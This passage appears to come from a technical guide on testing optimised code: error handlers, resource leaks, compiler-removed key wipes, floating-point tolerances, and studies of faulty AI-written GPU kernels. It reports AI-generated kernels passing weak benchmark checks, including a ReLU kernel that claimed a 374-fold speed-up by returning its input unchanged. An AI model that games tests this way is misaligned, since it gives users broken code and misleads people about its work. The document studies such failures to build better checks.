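Comparing the old and new source code is still useful for review. A developer can list every statement in the old version that raises an error or checks a condition, find its replacement in the new version and write a test that triggers it. Without the test, a reviewer could easily miss the fault in `add_payments_fast`, which contains the same check as the original but runs it too late.

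### Why error handlers need their own tests

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) provides the strongest evidence for testing error handlers. It covers 198 user-reported failures in five distributed systems that store or process data, including Cassandra, HBase and Redis. In 48 of the failures, all or most users lost normal access to the system. Of these, 44 (92%) happened because the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. The same cause accounted for 25% of the less severe failures.

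Simple checks of the error-handling code could have caught 58% of the 48 severe failures. In 35% of the failures, the error handler ignored the error, shut down the system for too broad a range of errors, or contained an unfinished "TODO". In another 23%, any test that ran the faulty handler would have exposed the bug.

In one case, HBase had to split a table that had grown too large. It deleted the old table's entry from its index, and then the split failed because of an unreliable file system. The error handler only logged a message. The index was left with neither the old entry nor the new ones, and users lost data. As with the early writes in `add_payments_fast`, the damage came from what the program had done before the error.

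Yuan and colleagues studied only failures that had reached users, so the 92% doesn't show how often error handling goes wrong in general. These failures occurred even though the systems' developers had already used random fault injection, which means making operations fail on purpose to test how the program responds. Some handlers run only after an unusual sequence of events, which random faults rarely produce. Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from each handler and working backwards to a test that reaches it.

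### Invalid inputs and injected faults

Failures caused by invalid input are the easiest to test. For `total_payments`, invalid inputs include a wrong token, a missing file and a damaged line. The harness should test these problems one at a time and then in pairs, because single problems don't show the order of the checks. For example, a version that opens the file before checking the token gives the right error for a wrong token or a missing file alone, but the wrong error when both occur.

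Other failures need fault injection:

| Fault | How to cause it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Full disk | Run each version on a small file system of fixed size, or write to Linux's `/dev/full`, where every write fails | A program that collects its output in memory may not get the error until it closes the file |
| Refused connection | Connect to a port on the same machine where no program is listening | The new version may retry more often or give up sooner |
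| Failed memory allocation | Use a test allocator that refuses a chosen request | Linux often grants requests that it can't meet and kills a program later, so using up real memory is a poor test |

To cover every point of failure, the harness can make the first operation fail, then the second in a new run, and so on until a run finishes without reaching the fault. This works well for testing one version, but two versions may perform different numbers of operations. If the new version joins all its log lines into one write, a fault on the fifth write never occurs. Giving both versions a disk with the same amount of free space is a fairer test. Their logs may still end up with different amounts of text, so the list of behaviour to preserve has to define an acceptable result, such as "the caller gets an error, and the log contains only complete lines".

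That list currently covers only successful writes to the log. If the new version writes the log line in a background thread, `total_payments` can return a total before the write fails, whereas the original would have raised an error. This change is acceptable only if a payment total may exist without a log entry, which the developer should decide before testing.

After each failure, the harness should compare the files, the database and any objects that the caller can still use. It should also check whether the failed call left files open. Then it should remove the fault and try again, as a real caller would:

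```python
def fail_then_retry(function):
    with tempfile.TemporaryDirectory() as folder:
        path = Path(folder) / "payments.txt"
        path.touch()
        record = []
        for last in ["-3", "3.00"]:
            amounts = [Decimal("12.50"), Decimal("7.25"), Decimal(last)]
            try:
                function(path, amounts)
                record.append("success")
            except Exception as e:
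                record.append(type(e).__name__)
            record.append(path.read_text())
        return record
```

For both versions of `add_payments`, the record shows a `ValueError` followed by a success, but the file contents differ. After the first call, the original's file is still empty, while the faster version's already contains payments. After the retry, the faster version has recorded two payments twice. When a failed call leaves everything as it was, programmers call this the strong exception guarantee. The original provides it only for invalid amounts. If the disk fills up halfway through its second loop, the original also leaves some of the payments in the file. The two versions could therefore match in a full-disk test even though both have this fault.

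## Testing that resources are released and secrets erased

A function can return the right value, or raise the right error, and still leave a file open or a password in memory. An open file may cause no problems until thousands of calls later, and a leftover password matters only if someone reads the program's memory. Optimisation is particularly likely to break cleanup, because skipping it saves time without changing any result.

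### How long a leak takes to cause a failure

Suppose an optimised function fails to release one file handle (the number that identifies an open file) on each call, and the process has the usual Linux limit of 1,024 handles. Standard input, output and error already use three, so the 1,022nd call fails. A test that makes only 100 calls passes, with 103 handles still in use.

With a limit of L handles, b of them in use at the start, and a share e of calls that lose one, the failure comes after about

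(L − b) / e

calls. If the function leaks only on damaged files, and one file in 1,000 is damaged, that is about a million calls. A service that handles ten calls a second would run for 28 hours before it failed, so a nightly restart would hide the fault.

It is much quicker to count handles than to wait for them to run out. On Linux, the folder `/proc/self/fd` has one entry for each handle in use:

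```python
def handle_growth(function, inputs):
    before = len(os.listdir("/proc/self/fd"))
    for arguments in inputs:
        try:
            function(*arguments)
        except Exception:
            pass
    return len(os.listdir("/proc/self/fd")) - before
```

The original `total_payments` leaves no files open. The version that keeps every payments file open leaves 100 open after calls on 100 different files, but only 1 if the tester passes the same file 100 times. Some of the inputs should be damaged files, so that the test also covers the error path.

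Garbage collection, which frees objects that a program no longer uses, can hide a missing `close`. CPython, the standard version of Python, closes a file as soon as nothing refers to it, so if a rewrite drops the `with` statement, the number of open files usually doesn't grow. PyPy, a faster implementation, closes such files only when its garbage collector runs, so a team that switches to PyPy for speed may run out of file handles. A program can also run out of handles in CPython if it saves exceptions for a later report, because each exception refers to the local variables of the functions it passed through and so keeps any files in them open. Running the tests with `python -X dev` gives a warning for each file that closes only because nothing refers to it any more.

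### Locks, connections, temporary files and memory

Other resources need their own checks:

| Resource | When the leak causes trouble | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | When another thread needs the lock and waits forever | After each call, try to take the lock from a second thread, with a time limit |
| Database connection | After ten leaks, if the program shares a pool of ten connections | Count the connections in use before and after |
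| Temporary file | When the disk fills up, perhaps weeks later | List the temporary folder before and after |
| Memory | When the operating system kills the process | Record memory use over a long run, as for a cache |

The lock check needs a second thread because some locks, such as Python's `RLock`, let the thread that already holds them take them again. With such a lock, a test with one thread would pass even if the code had failed to release it.

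Testing for memory leaks requires the longest runs, because a program's memory use goes up and down even without a leak. A leak of 1 KB per call adds only 100 KB in 100 calls, but 1 GB in a million. Leak detectors such as LeakSanitizer and Valgrind can find some leaks after a single call. They look for blocks of memory that no pointer leads to, and show which line allocated each one. They don't count a global cache that grows forever as lost, because the program can still reach it, so the long run is still necessary.

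Threads can leak too. Programs in the Go language run tasks concurrently in lightweight threads called goroutines. *Accepted proposal* (2026) gives an example that could easily result from an attempt to speed up a loop. A function starts one goroutine per task, and each goroutine waits until the function receives its result. The function returns as soon as it receives an error. If the first of ten results is an error, the caller correctly gets that error, but the other nine goroutines wait until the program ends.

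Go 1.27, released in August 2026, can list leaked goroutines. According to its release notes (Go, 2026), the garbage collector looks for goroutines that are waiting for a lock or a message and that no running code could wake. The collector can miss a leak if the lock is in a global variable, because running code can still reach the lock even if it never releases it.

### How a compiler deletes an erasure

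Programs that handle keys and passwords often overwrite them after use, so that a later bug can't expose them. This C function signs a payment and then fills the key with zeros:

```c
void sign_payment(const char *payment)
{
    unsigned char key[32];
    load_key(key);
    sign(payment, key);
    memset(key, 0, sizeof key);
}
```

An optimising compiler may treat it as if the programmer had written:

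```c
void sign_payment(const char *payment)
{
    unsigned char key[32];
    load_key(key);
    sign(payment, key);
}
```

The variable `key` stops existing when the function returns, so no correct program can read the zeros written to it. Compiler writers call such a write a dead store and its removal dead-store elimination. The C standard allows this removal because the contents of unreachable memory aren't part of a program's observable behaviour. Both versions produce the same signature, but the one without the write leaves the key in memory until something else overwrites it.

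*Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful* (Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues, 2017) traces complaints about compilers removing code that erases secrets back to a GCC bug report from 2002. In 2016 the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers, fixed a flaw that let a malicious server read users' private keys. A bug exposed memory where faulty wipes had left the keys. A report to Sourceware identifies the wiping problem in glibc too, where a function clears a user's secret key with plain `memset` just before it returns.

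Checking that removing a dead store is safe for secrets is harder than checking that it preserves results. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that an algorithm can check the results in polynomial time, so the work grows moderately with program size. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the removal has introduced a new leak. They therefore propose a method that removes a store only when it can show that doing so is safe, so it keeps some that could safely be removed.

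### Workarounds and how well they work

Yang and colleagues surveyed the tricks programmers use to keep a wipe in the compiled program. They rated a trick "effective" if it is guaranteed to work, "effective in practice" if it worked with every compiler and setting they tried, and "flawed" if it failed in at least one case.

| Technique | Rating | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A wiping function supplied by the system, such as Windows' `SecureZeroMemory` | Effective | Available only on some systems |
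| A wipe written in assembly language | Effective | Needs a separate version for each type of processor |
| Calling `memset` through a volatile function pointer | Effective in practice | C requires the program to read the pointer, but not to make the call |
| Writing zeros through a volatile data pointer | Effective in practice | C lets each compiler decide whether this counts as a volatile access |
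| Following `memset` with a memory barrier, an instruction to the compiler to assume that other code may read the memory | Effective in practice | One form of the barrier may fail with Clang |
| Following `memset` with a call to an empty function that the linker could replace | Flawed | Fails if the compiler can see the whole program |
| Switching off the compiler's built-in `memset` | Flawed | With some glibc settings, the program uses the built-in version anyway |

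Link-time optimisation lets the compiler analyse all the source files together. Simon and colleagues put the usual gain at 5–10%, so developers have a good reason to turn it on, but the compiler may then delete a wipe even though the source code hasn't changed.

Sourceware's later glibc manual page, *Erasing Sensitive Data*, advises against wiping through a volatile data pointer because some compilers ignore "volatile" on the pointer and remove the wipe. The technique worked with all three compilers that Yang and colleagues tried, but anyone who relies on it needs to check again after each compiler upgrade.

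Yang and colleagues also examined 11 security projects, using the versions current in October 2016. They modified Clang to report each write that it removed because nothing used the memory afterwards, and checked the reports by hand. The compiler had removed 51 wipes, 32 of which covered sensitive data. Four projects had a flawed wiping function, and another four had a sound one but didn't use it everywhere. Only Bitcoin, OpenSSH and OpenSSL had a sound function and used it consistently. All 11 projects had tried to protect their secrets, so wiping code in the source is weak evidence that the compiled program erases them.

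### Copies that the source code doesn't show

A wipe that survives compilation still clears only one copy of the secret. A processor holds the values it is working on in a small number of registers. The compiled code saves some of these values to the stack, the area of memory that holds functions' local variables, when it runs out of registers and around function calls. These copies have no name in the source code, so the programmer can't overwrite them.

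*High-assurance zeroization* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a widely used encryption routine. The routine's variables take up 328 bytes, but GCC reserved 464 bytes of stack for it. Some of the extra 136 bytes are padding, but most hold data that doesn't appear in the source.

Simon and colleagues built a tool on top of Valgrind that marks secret data and follows it as a program runs. They found that OpenSSL, mbedTLS and GnuPG left a lot of secret data on the stack. Recursive functions and functions that format text were especially likely to do this. Most of the leftovers were only 64 bits long, but some processors have registers that can hold a complete 128-bit key.

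Ordinary source code can leave copies of secrets too. In the encryption library libsodium, the outer function of one cipher wiped the structure that held the key, but an inner function had already copied the whole structure into its own local variables and didn't wipe them. Arranz Olmos and colleagues wrote a small program with a memory bug and recovered the key from it. OpenSSL's version of the cipher behaved the same way.

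The maintainers of both libraries confirmed the findings but didn't consider them vulnerabilities, because neither library is guaranteed to erase every secret. The list of behaviour to preserve should therefore state which secrets must be erased and by when. `total_payments` can't be guaranteed to erase its token, because a Python program can't overwrite a string.

### Where the remedies stand

C23, the latest edition of the C standard, has a function called `memset_explicit`, and compilers are not allowed to remove calls to it. fuz (2024) added it to FreeBSD in *lib/libc/string*, and NetBSD 11.0 has it, according to its manual page (NetBSD, 2024). Glibc 2.43 also has it, in the GNU C Library's *memset_explicit.c*. Existing programs still have to switch to it. In April 2026, gniibe proposed using it in the encryption library *libgcrypt*, and the request is still open.

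`memset_explicit` doesn't clear hidden copies of a secret, and it can create one. If a key has been in registers the whole time, the program has to copy it to memory before `memset_explicit` can overwrite it. The wipe then clears the new copy and leaves the original in the registers. According to the glibc manual, using the function is still better than not using it in most situations.

Clearing the hidden copies requires the compiler's help. Simon and colleagues made a version of Clang that clears the stack and registers when a marked function returns. Their first design cleared them after every function and made programs run 1.86 times slower, or 3.39 times slower if it also allowed for interruptions by the operating system. Their second design recorded how much stack the program had used and cleared it once at the end, which slowed programs by only 1–2%. According to Arranz Olmos and colleagues,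 neither GCC nor Clang had adopted stack erasure as of 2023, although both could clear registers.

Jasmin, a language and compiler for cryptography, doesn't allow recursion, so its compiler can work out in advance the most stack a routine could need. It then adds code that clears all of that stack just before the routine returns. Arranz Olmos and colleagues extended the compiler's machine-checked proof to cover this step. The overhead stayed below 2%, except for very fast ciphers on short inputs. Erasure now also works on RISC-V processors (OCaml's *Module Jasmin.Riscv_stack_zeroization*, March 2026 release). The caller still has to wipe the keys it passed in.

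Go has a package for erasing secrets, `runtime/secret`, which was still experimental in August 2026. A programmer passes a function to `secret.Do`, which runs it and then clears the registers and stack it used. According to the documentation, Go's *secret* (2026), other memory that the function allocated is erased only once the garbage collector finds that the program no longer refers to it. Global variables are not protected, so if a developer caches a key in one to speed up a program, `secret.Do` will not erase the key. The package works only on Linux with two types of processor. Elsewhere `secret.Do` runs the function without erasing anything, so a program can pass its tests on systems where its keys are unprotected.

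### Checking that a secret has gone

To check that the compiler kept a wipe, a developer can disassemble the compiled program (turn the machine code back into readable instructions) and look for the wipe at the end of the function. Ma, Kaufman and colleagues (2025), in *We just did not have that on the embedded system*, did this for 47 entries in a security competition for small devices, because the source code doesn't show what the compiler changed. The build must use the same compiler and settings as the released program, including link-time optimisation. Searching for the word `memset` isn't enough, because the compiler often replaces the call with a few instructions that write zeros directly.

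Disassembly is a poor way to find hidden copies, so the harness should also search memory for a known key. Go's developers test `runtime/secret` this way. Their test program uses an eight-byte secret and then crashes on purpose, which makes Linux save the program's memory and registers in a core dump. The test searches the dump for the last seven bytes of the secret. The first byte varies, so a match shows which use of the secret left the copy. The test also reports the register or area of memory that holds the copy.

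Seven bytes are enough to rule out coincidence. They can take 2⁵⁶ values, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, and a 100 MB dump has about 10⁸ places where a match could start. If the dump's contents were random, the chance of a false match would be about one in 700 million.

The harness should take the dump as soon as the function returns, because later calls may overwrite leftover copies of the key and make the erasure look more complete than it was. The tester also has to clear the planted original before the dump, or the search will find it. Running the scan once with the wipe removed is a useful check, because if the scan doesn't find the key then, a clean result for the optimised version is not evidence that the key was erased.

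A scan finds only exact copies, so it misses a key that the program has split between two registers or stored in reverse byte order. Many ciphers expand the key into a longer series of values before using it, and an attacker may be able to recover the key from these values. The harness should search for them too, especially if the optimised version saves time by computing them once and keeping them.

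## Judging numerical results that may differ slightly

The harness for `total_payments` compares totals exactly. This is right because `Decimal` gives one correct answer for these amounts, and a harness that accepted differences of up to 0.01 would miss the rounding fault that turns 1.005 into 1.00. Most scientific programs and AI models use binary floating-point numbers. Two correct versions of a floating-point calculation often give slightly different results, so an exact comparison would reject many good optimisations.

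### Why regrouping a sum changes it

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer has to round the result of almost every operation. Double precision, which uses 64 bits, keeps about 16 decimal digits. Near 10¹⁶, neighbouring doubles are 2 apart, so the computer rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 to 10¹⁶. The result of a sum therefore depends on how the program groups it:

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

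(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

Floating-point addition is not associative, so regrouping a sum can change the result. Regrouping is also one of the main ways to speed up a sum. A processor can add several numbers at once if the program keeps several running totals and combines them at the end, and a graphics processor may split one sum among thousands of threads. The regrouped sum is often more accurate than the original because each running total stays smaller and loses less to rounding.

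Compilers for C normally keep the programmer's grouping. GCC's `-ffast-math` option lets the compiler rearrange floating-point calculations as if they were exact, which breaks code that depends on how rounding works. A well-known example is Kahan summation, which measures the rounding error of each addition and corrects for it in the next:

```c
double sum = 0, c = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
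    double y = x[i] - c;
    double t = sum + y;
    c = (t - sum) - y;    /* rounding error of this addition */
    sum = t;
}
```

A plain loop that adds 10¹⁶, 1 and 1 returns 10¹⁶ because rounding discards each 1. In the Kahan loop, `sum` is still 10¹⁶ after the first 1, but `c` is −1. On the next step `y` becomes 2, and the loop returns the correct 10¹⁶ + 2. In exact arithmetic `t - sum` equals `y`, so `c` would always be zero. `-ffast-math` lets the compiler simplify the code as if the arithmetic were exact, so it may delete the correction and leave the plain loop.

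The option also lets the compiler assume that no value is infinite or NaN (the result of operations such as 0/0). The compiler may then treat `isnan(x)` as always false and remove the test, so a program that relied on the test to reject damaged readings would use them in its calculations.

### A library that changes other code's arithmetic

Non-zero doubles smaller in magnitude than about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ are called subnormal numbers. Many processors handle them slowly, so x86 processors have settings that replace them with zero, which is usually called flush-to-zero. Each thread has its own copy of these settings, and they apply to all the code it runs.

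Before version 13, when GCC linked a program or shared library with `-ffast-math` on x86 Linux, it added start-up code that turned these settings on. In a shared library, this code ran when the library was loaded. Importing a Python package could therefore change the results of unrelated code in the same thread, even if the program barely used the package.

Suppose a = 4 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ and b = 2.5 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, and a function calculates 1 / (a − b) after checking that a and b differ. Normally it returns about 6.7 × 10³⁰⁷. With flush-to-zero on, the check still passes, but a − b becomes zero and Python raises a `ZeroDivisionError`.

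Since version 13, released in 2023, GCC no longer adds the start-up code to shared libraries, though it still adds it to complete programs. Libraries built with older versions keep the problem until somebody rebuilds them with a newer one. A harness can detect the change by calculating `sys.float_info.min / 2` before and after loading the new version, in the same thread. If the result changes to zero, the library has turned on flush-to-zero.

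### The usual tolerance rule

Tests of numerical code usually accept a new result a if it is close enough to a reference result b:

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|

The relative tolerance, rtol, allows larger errors in larger results. The absolute tolerance, atol, covers results near zero, where rtol allows almost no error. With atol = 0.001 and rtol = 0.01, a reference value of 200 allows an error of 2.001.

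Applied literally, the rule fails for infinite values. If b is infinite, the right-hand side is infinite too, so the rule accepts any finite a. NaN causes a different problem, because every ordering comparison with NaN is false. A test that reports a fault when `abs(a - b) > limit` will never report a NaN. This version handles both:

```python
def close(a, b, atol, rtol):
    if math.isnan(b):
        return math.isnan(a)
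    if math.isinf(b):
        return a == b
    return abs(a - b) <= atol + rtol * abs(b)
```

The right tolerance depends partly on the number format. AI kernels mostly use float32, float16 and bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers nearly the same range as float32 with far fewer digits. According to drisspg (2025), the default tolerances in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, are meant to allow only for rounding error. KernelBench's tolerances are mostly looser. KernelBench used to allow 0.01 for every format. It still does for the two 16-bit formats (Shi, 2026, *Beyond atol and rtol*), but its current limit for float32 is 0.0001.

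| Format | Significant bits | PyTorch's `assert_close` | KernelBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 24 | rtol 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, atol 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ for both |
| float16 | 11 | rtol 10⁻³, atol 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² for both |
| bfloat16 | 8 | rtol 1.6 × 10⁻², atol 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² for both |

One tolerance per format is still too crude, because the error in correct code varies widely between operations. *MKEvolve* (2026) reports that the largest errors of correct kernels in float32 ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁹ for softmax to 10⁻³ for a two-dimensional convolution, and in bfloat16 from 3 × 10⁻⁵ for softmax to 0.5 for matrix multiplication.

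### Faults that a tolerance hides

If atol is 0.01 and every correct output is below 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. In *Measuring the Checker* (2026), Du, Luu and colleagues found a KernelBench task where this happens. The task applies softmax to 393,216 numbers at a time, and since the results add up to one, they average about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. Even the current float32 tolerance is 40 times that average, so zeros would still pass. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab had already repaired some tasks whose outputs were close to zero. A harness can catch the problem by comparing an all-zero output with the reference and checking that the comparison fails.

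Tests written by hand can be looser still. In Liger-Kernel, a library for training language models, Shi found a test with an absolute tolerance of 10,000. In vLLM, another library, a test with both tolerances set to 0.5 failed to catch a kernel that read from the wrong place in memory. Shi estimates that, in the histories of 11 kernel libraries, developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them.

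A tolerance can also hide a switch to lower precision. If a kernel keeps a running total in float16 and repeatedly adds 1, the total stops growing at 2,048, because the next float16 number is 2,050 and 2,049 rounds back down. A test that adds 1 only 1,000 times would pass. Du and colleagues put 271 precision faults into correct kernels, and KernelBench's check missed 78.6% of them at a tolerance of 0.01.

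Lower precision may be legitimate, but then both versions should be allowed to use it. TF32 is a fast mode for multiplying float32 matrices that keeps only 11 significant bits of each input. PyTorch's documentation recommends it for networks that don't need full float32 precision. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much TF32 affects reported speed-ups. On tasks that combine several operations, kernels written by GPT-5.5 averaged 1.67 times PyTorch's speed when PyTorch had TF32 turned off, but only 0.88 times when it was on.

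Some faults appear only with larger or more varied inputs. A careful softmax subtracts the largest input from every input before calculating exponentials. Leaving out that step saves time and makes no difference for inputs between 0 and 1, which KernelBench often uses. But for the inputs 100 and 99, both exponentials overflow to infinity in float32, and the kernel returns NaN instead of about 0.73 and 0.27. Zhang and colleagues also found a GPT-5.5 kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The kernel scored a 374-fold speed-up by returning any input of the test's shape unchanged, which was correct only because the test had no negative numbers.

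Small errors can also build up when a program feeds each result into the next step. If every step makes a value 0.1% too large, after 1,000 steps it is about 2.7 times the correct value. If the 0.1% errors are randomly positive or negative, they partly cancel and typically add up to about 3%. Both cases would pass the same single-step tolerance, so the harness should also compare the versions after a realistic number of steps and check whether the errors mostly have the same sign.

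The opposite can happen in a neural network, where later layers may hide an early fault. Du and colleagues put faults into 48 complete networks, and KernelBench's inputs failed to expose 43.0% of the altered versions, compared with 25.7% for single operations. Some of those alterations may have been harmless. When the researchers counted only faults that they had exposed with some valid input, KernelBench's inputs missed 17.3% in the networks and 16.9% in single operations, but the researchers had searched for such inputs less thoroughly in the networks. *MKEvolve* describes a way to avoid the problem by checking each step's result against its own tolerance, in addition to checking the final output.

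### Correct results that a tolerance rejects

When positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, a small rounding error can be large compared with the result. Suppose a program adds 10,000 float32 numbers, each close to 1 or −1, and the exact total is 0.1. Two correct versions that add the numbers in different orders could differ by a few hundredths. A relative tolerance of 1% would allow a difference of only 0.001.

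The reference can also be less accurate than the new version. For one bfloat16 result in Liger-Kernel, the exact value was about 0.001465. The kernel returned 0.001465, but PyTorch returned 0.001816, which is 24% too high, so a test against PyTorch would have rejected the more accurate result. PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of Shi's correct Liger-Kernel runs, often for this reason.

### How many faulty kernels pass

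Three 2026 studies tried to measure how many faulty kernels the usual checks accept, and their figures don't count the same thing.

Du and colleagues made small, rule-based changes to correct kernels, such as replacing a plus with a minus or removing a bounds check. They kept 7,384 faults that at least one valid input could expose. KernelBench's check, which uses five random inputs, missed 1,248 of them (16.9%). This measures how thorough the check is, but doesn't measure how often AI models make such mistakes. They used the old tolerance of 0.01, so the current float32 tolerance would probably catch more.

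Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested 15 correct kernels and nine with faults modelled on mistakes that AI models make. The test ran each kernel on inputs of different sizes and compared the results with a float64 calculation. It caught all nine faults and accepted all 15 correct kernels. Sarkar then added one more correct kernel and one more faulty one, and repeated the test on five types of graphics processor. The verdicts were the same on each.

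Varying the input size mattered most for a softmax kernel that mishandled the end of each row. It passed on all ten ordinary sizes but failed on six of ten chosen to be awkward, such as a row of three numbers. Sarkar's claim that a standard fixed-size check accepts all nine faulty kernels is harder to assess, because Sarkar doesn't give the check's settings. One of the kernels leaves out a factor of 0.5, so its results are twice what they should be. A tolerance of 0.01 would normally catch that unless the outputs were tiny.

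In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) examined 2,638 kernels that AI models had written to replace PyTorch code. The kernels came from a public collection that recorded a speed-up for each one, which Shah and Shrestha took to mean that the collection's own tests had accepted it. They applied ten checks, covering different sizes, formats and extreme values among other things. Two figures from this study need careful reading:

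- **62.1%** (1,639 kernels) failed at least one check or didn't run. Some of these failures depend on the chosen tolerance.
- **39.5%** (1,043 kernels) failed in a way that no tolerance could excuse. Of these, 868 mishandled NaN or infinite inputs, usually by returning an ordinary number where PyTorch returned NaN or infinity. Another 126 gave different results on repeated runs, 62 didn't run, 25 reused the memory of an earlier result and 16 caused an error on the graphics processor. Some kernels had more than one of these faults.

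Without the test for NaN and infinite values, the 39.5% falls to 8.7% and the 62.1% to 42.9%, so neither original figure is the share of kernels that give wrong answers on ordinary inputs. Whether to count that test depends on how people use the kernel. During training, developers use NaNs to spot calculations that have gone wrong, and a kernel that replaces a NaN with an ordinary number hides the problem. A program that rejects NaN and infinite values before they reach the kernel wouldn't be affected.

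The remaining failures still matter. One kernel returned NaN for ordinary inputs of a million. Shah and Shrestha reviewed 31 disputed cases by hand and judged 16 clearly broken, eight dependent on the tolerance and seven outside the scope of the study.

A tighter tolerance would have improved KernelBench's check only a little. With five random inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, the check accepted 1,487 kernels that failed Shah and Shrestha's checks. With the tighter limit it now uses for float32, it still accepted 1,263 such kernels. The larger weakness was that the check used only ordinary inputs of a single size.

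### What each remedy costs

Better checks take more work, and each of them can reject a correct version.

| Remedy | Cost | What it can wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|
| An error bound derived for each operation | Somebody has to specify where the calculation rounds | A version that rounds at a step missing from the specification |
| A higher-precision reference | A slower extra calculation that uses more memory | A version less accurate than the old one but good enough for its users |
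| Identical bits on repeated runs | Extra runs, and perhaps slower code to fix the order of additions | A correct sum whose order of additions varies |
| NaN and infinite inputs | Extra runs and a decision about what should happen | Code that never receives such values |
| Extreme finite inputs | Extra runs and a check that each input is fair | A version whose normal rounding error exceeds a fixed tolerance |

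### Deriving or measuring the error bound

Each addition in a sum of n numbers can introduce a rounding error. If all the errors pointed the same way, the total error could reach about

n × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where u is the largest relative error of one rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in float32. Errors in random directions partly cancel, so the total usually grows with √n instead of n. For 10,000 numbers of size 1, the worst case is about 6, but the usual scale is 0.06. Both bounds use the sizes of the numbers before they cancel, so they stay valid when the final sum is close to zero.

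Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) use a simple version of this rule in *HPCAgent-Bench*. Their absolute tolerance grows with the square root of the number of terms and with the largest output. They also limit the combined error of all the outputs, because errors small enough to pass individually can still add up. They repaired the inputs of 201 existing tasks. On some of the original inputs, cancellation meant that no tolerance could both accept a reordered sum and reject a wrong result.

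Shi's tool, numoracle, calculates a separate error limit for every output. The tester writes a reference program that lists each operation and the format it rounds to, but leaves the order of additions open. The tool tracks the possible rounding errors through the program and rejects any result outside the limit. Shi tested it on 13 operations from three libraries. It rejected none of 33,960 runs of correct kernels and harmless variants, and caught 116 of 124 planted faults. Four fixed tolerance rules each caught between 59 and 83 of the faults.

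Shi also tried 400 ways of tuning fixed tolerances. Those that kept false alarms to 1% or less in every group of Liger-Kernel inputs caught at most 31 of that library's 53 faults, while numoracle caught 50. A tolerance that Shi tuned with knowledge of all the faults and test runs caught 52, but developers don't have that knowledge in advance. On degenerate inputs, where the values in a row nearly vanish or are nearly equal, the same tolerance rejected at least half of the correct runs.

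A typical reference program takes 2 to 29 lines, and checking a Liger-Kernel result took a median of 83 times as long as running the kernel. That is still only 5 to 14 milliseconds, so finding out where the kernel rounds is the greater burden. An early reference program specified the wrong format for one multiplication and caused false alarms. On unusual inputs, the tool also gave no verdict on 536 of 14,400 correct runs because it couldn't rule out an overflow.

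Basing the tolerance on the measured errors of a correct kernel takes less work. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) set it at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the largest errors. Detection of faulty runs rose from 73.2% to 82.4%, while false alarms rose from none to 20 in 1,882 correct runs. But in Shi's tests, the method rejected between 31% and 41% of later correct runs. A measured tolerance can reject correct runs on new inputs because a correct kernel's errors can be much larger on those inputs than on the ones measured.

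### Using a more precise reference

When checking an optimisation, it makes sense to compare both the old and new versions with a more precise calculation. *MetaKernelBench* (2026) does this in float64, giving the precise calculation the same rounded inputs as the kernel so that differences in the inputs don't count as errors. The new version's largest error may be at most three times the old version's largest error or three times the format's rounding unit multiplied by the largest exact output, whichever is greater. For example, if the old version's error of 2 × 10⁻⁶ sets the limit, the new version may be off by up to 6 × 10⁻⁶.

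This rule allows for calculations that are hard to do accurately, and it would reject the all-zero softmax. But it applies one limit to every output, so it can miss faults in small outputs when others are large. In float16, if the largest output is 1,000, the limit is at least 2.9, so a value of 2 could come back as zero and still pass. Checking large and small outputs separately would help.

Some calculations are too unstable for any comparison of this sort. In one KernelBench task, Du and colleagues found that the float32 reference differed from its float64 version by up to 0.74. A new float32 version could be as accurate as the reference and still fail. Such a calculation has to be made more stable before anyone can test an optimised version of it.

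Comparison with a float64 reference also doesn't show whether a new version reproduces intentional rounding. Liger-Kernel's developers added a rounding step to one kernel to match a widely used implementation. The kernel was more accurate without this step, but it didn't match what existing users had. The list of behaviour to preserve should therefore state whether the aim is accuracy or agreement with a particular implementation.

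### Repeated runs and extreme inputs

*AutoKernel* (2026) runs each kernel three times on the same input and requires bit-identical results before it measures speed. This check can reveal a data race between threads. It also rejects kernels that add partial sums in whatever order the threads finish, even if every result is within the rounding limit. Forcing a fixed order may make these kernels slower. Identical results help with debugging but aren't evidence of correctness, since a kernel that always returns zeros would also pass the check.

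Extreme inputs can also cause correct code to be rejected. Du and colleagues tested a correct float32 kernel that added 4,096 terms. When they multiplied its mixed positive and negative inputs by 300, the kernel failed KernelBench's tolerance check because cancellation made the rounding error large compared with the result. Much larger inputs of the same sign did not cause a failure, because the results, and so the allowed errors, grew with them. When they rebuilt the random testing method from *The Correctness Illusion* and ran it on KernelBench tasks, it rejected correct kernels 107 times.

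They avoided this by running every proposed input on a known correct kernel and discarding any input on which that kernel failed. They then chose the combinations of remaining inputs that exposed the most faults. Two chosen inputs per task caught 98.0% of the faults, compared with 83.1% for five random ones. When they chose the inputs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half, two inputs still caught 94.8%. Most pairs combined an input of ordinary random data with one designed to expose a particular weakness, such as an input whose size leaves the last block partly filled.

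## Testing code that runs in several threads

When a program has several threads, the order of their steps can change from run to run. Comparing the old and new versions in a single thread tries only one order, so it doesn't test whether either version is safe to use from several threads.

### A lost update, step by step

This C function counts payments. The lock lets only one thread at a time change the counter:

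```c
void record_payment(void)
{
    pthread_mutex_lock(&lock);
    count = count + 1;
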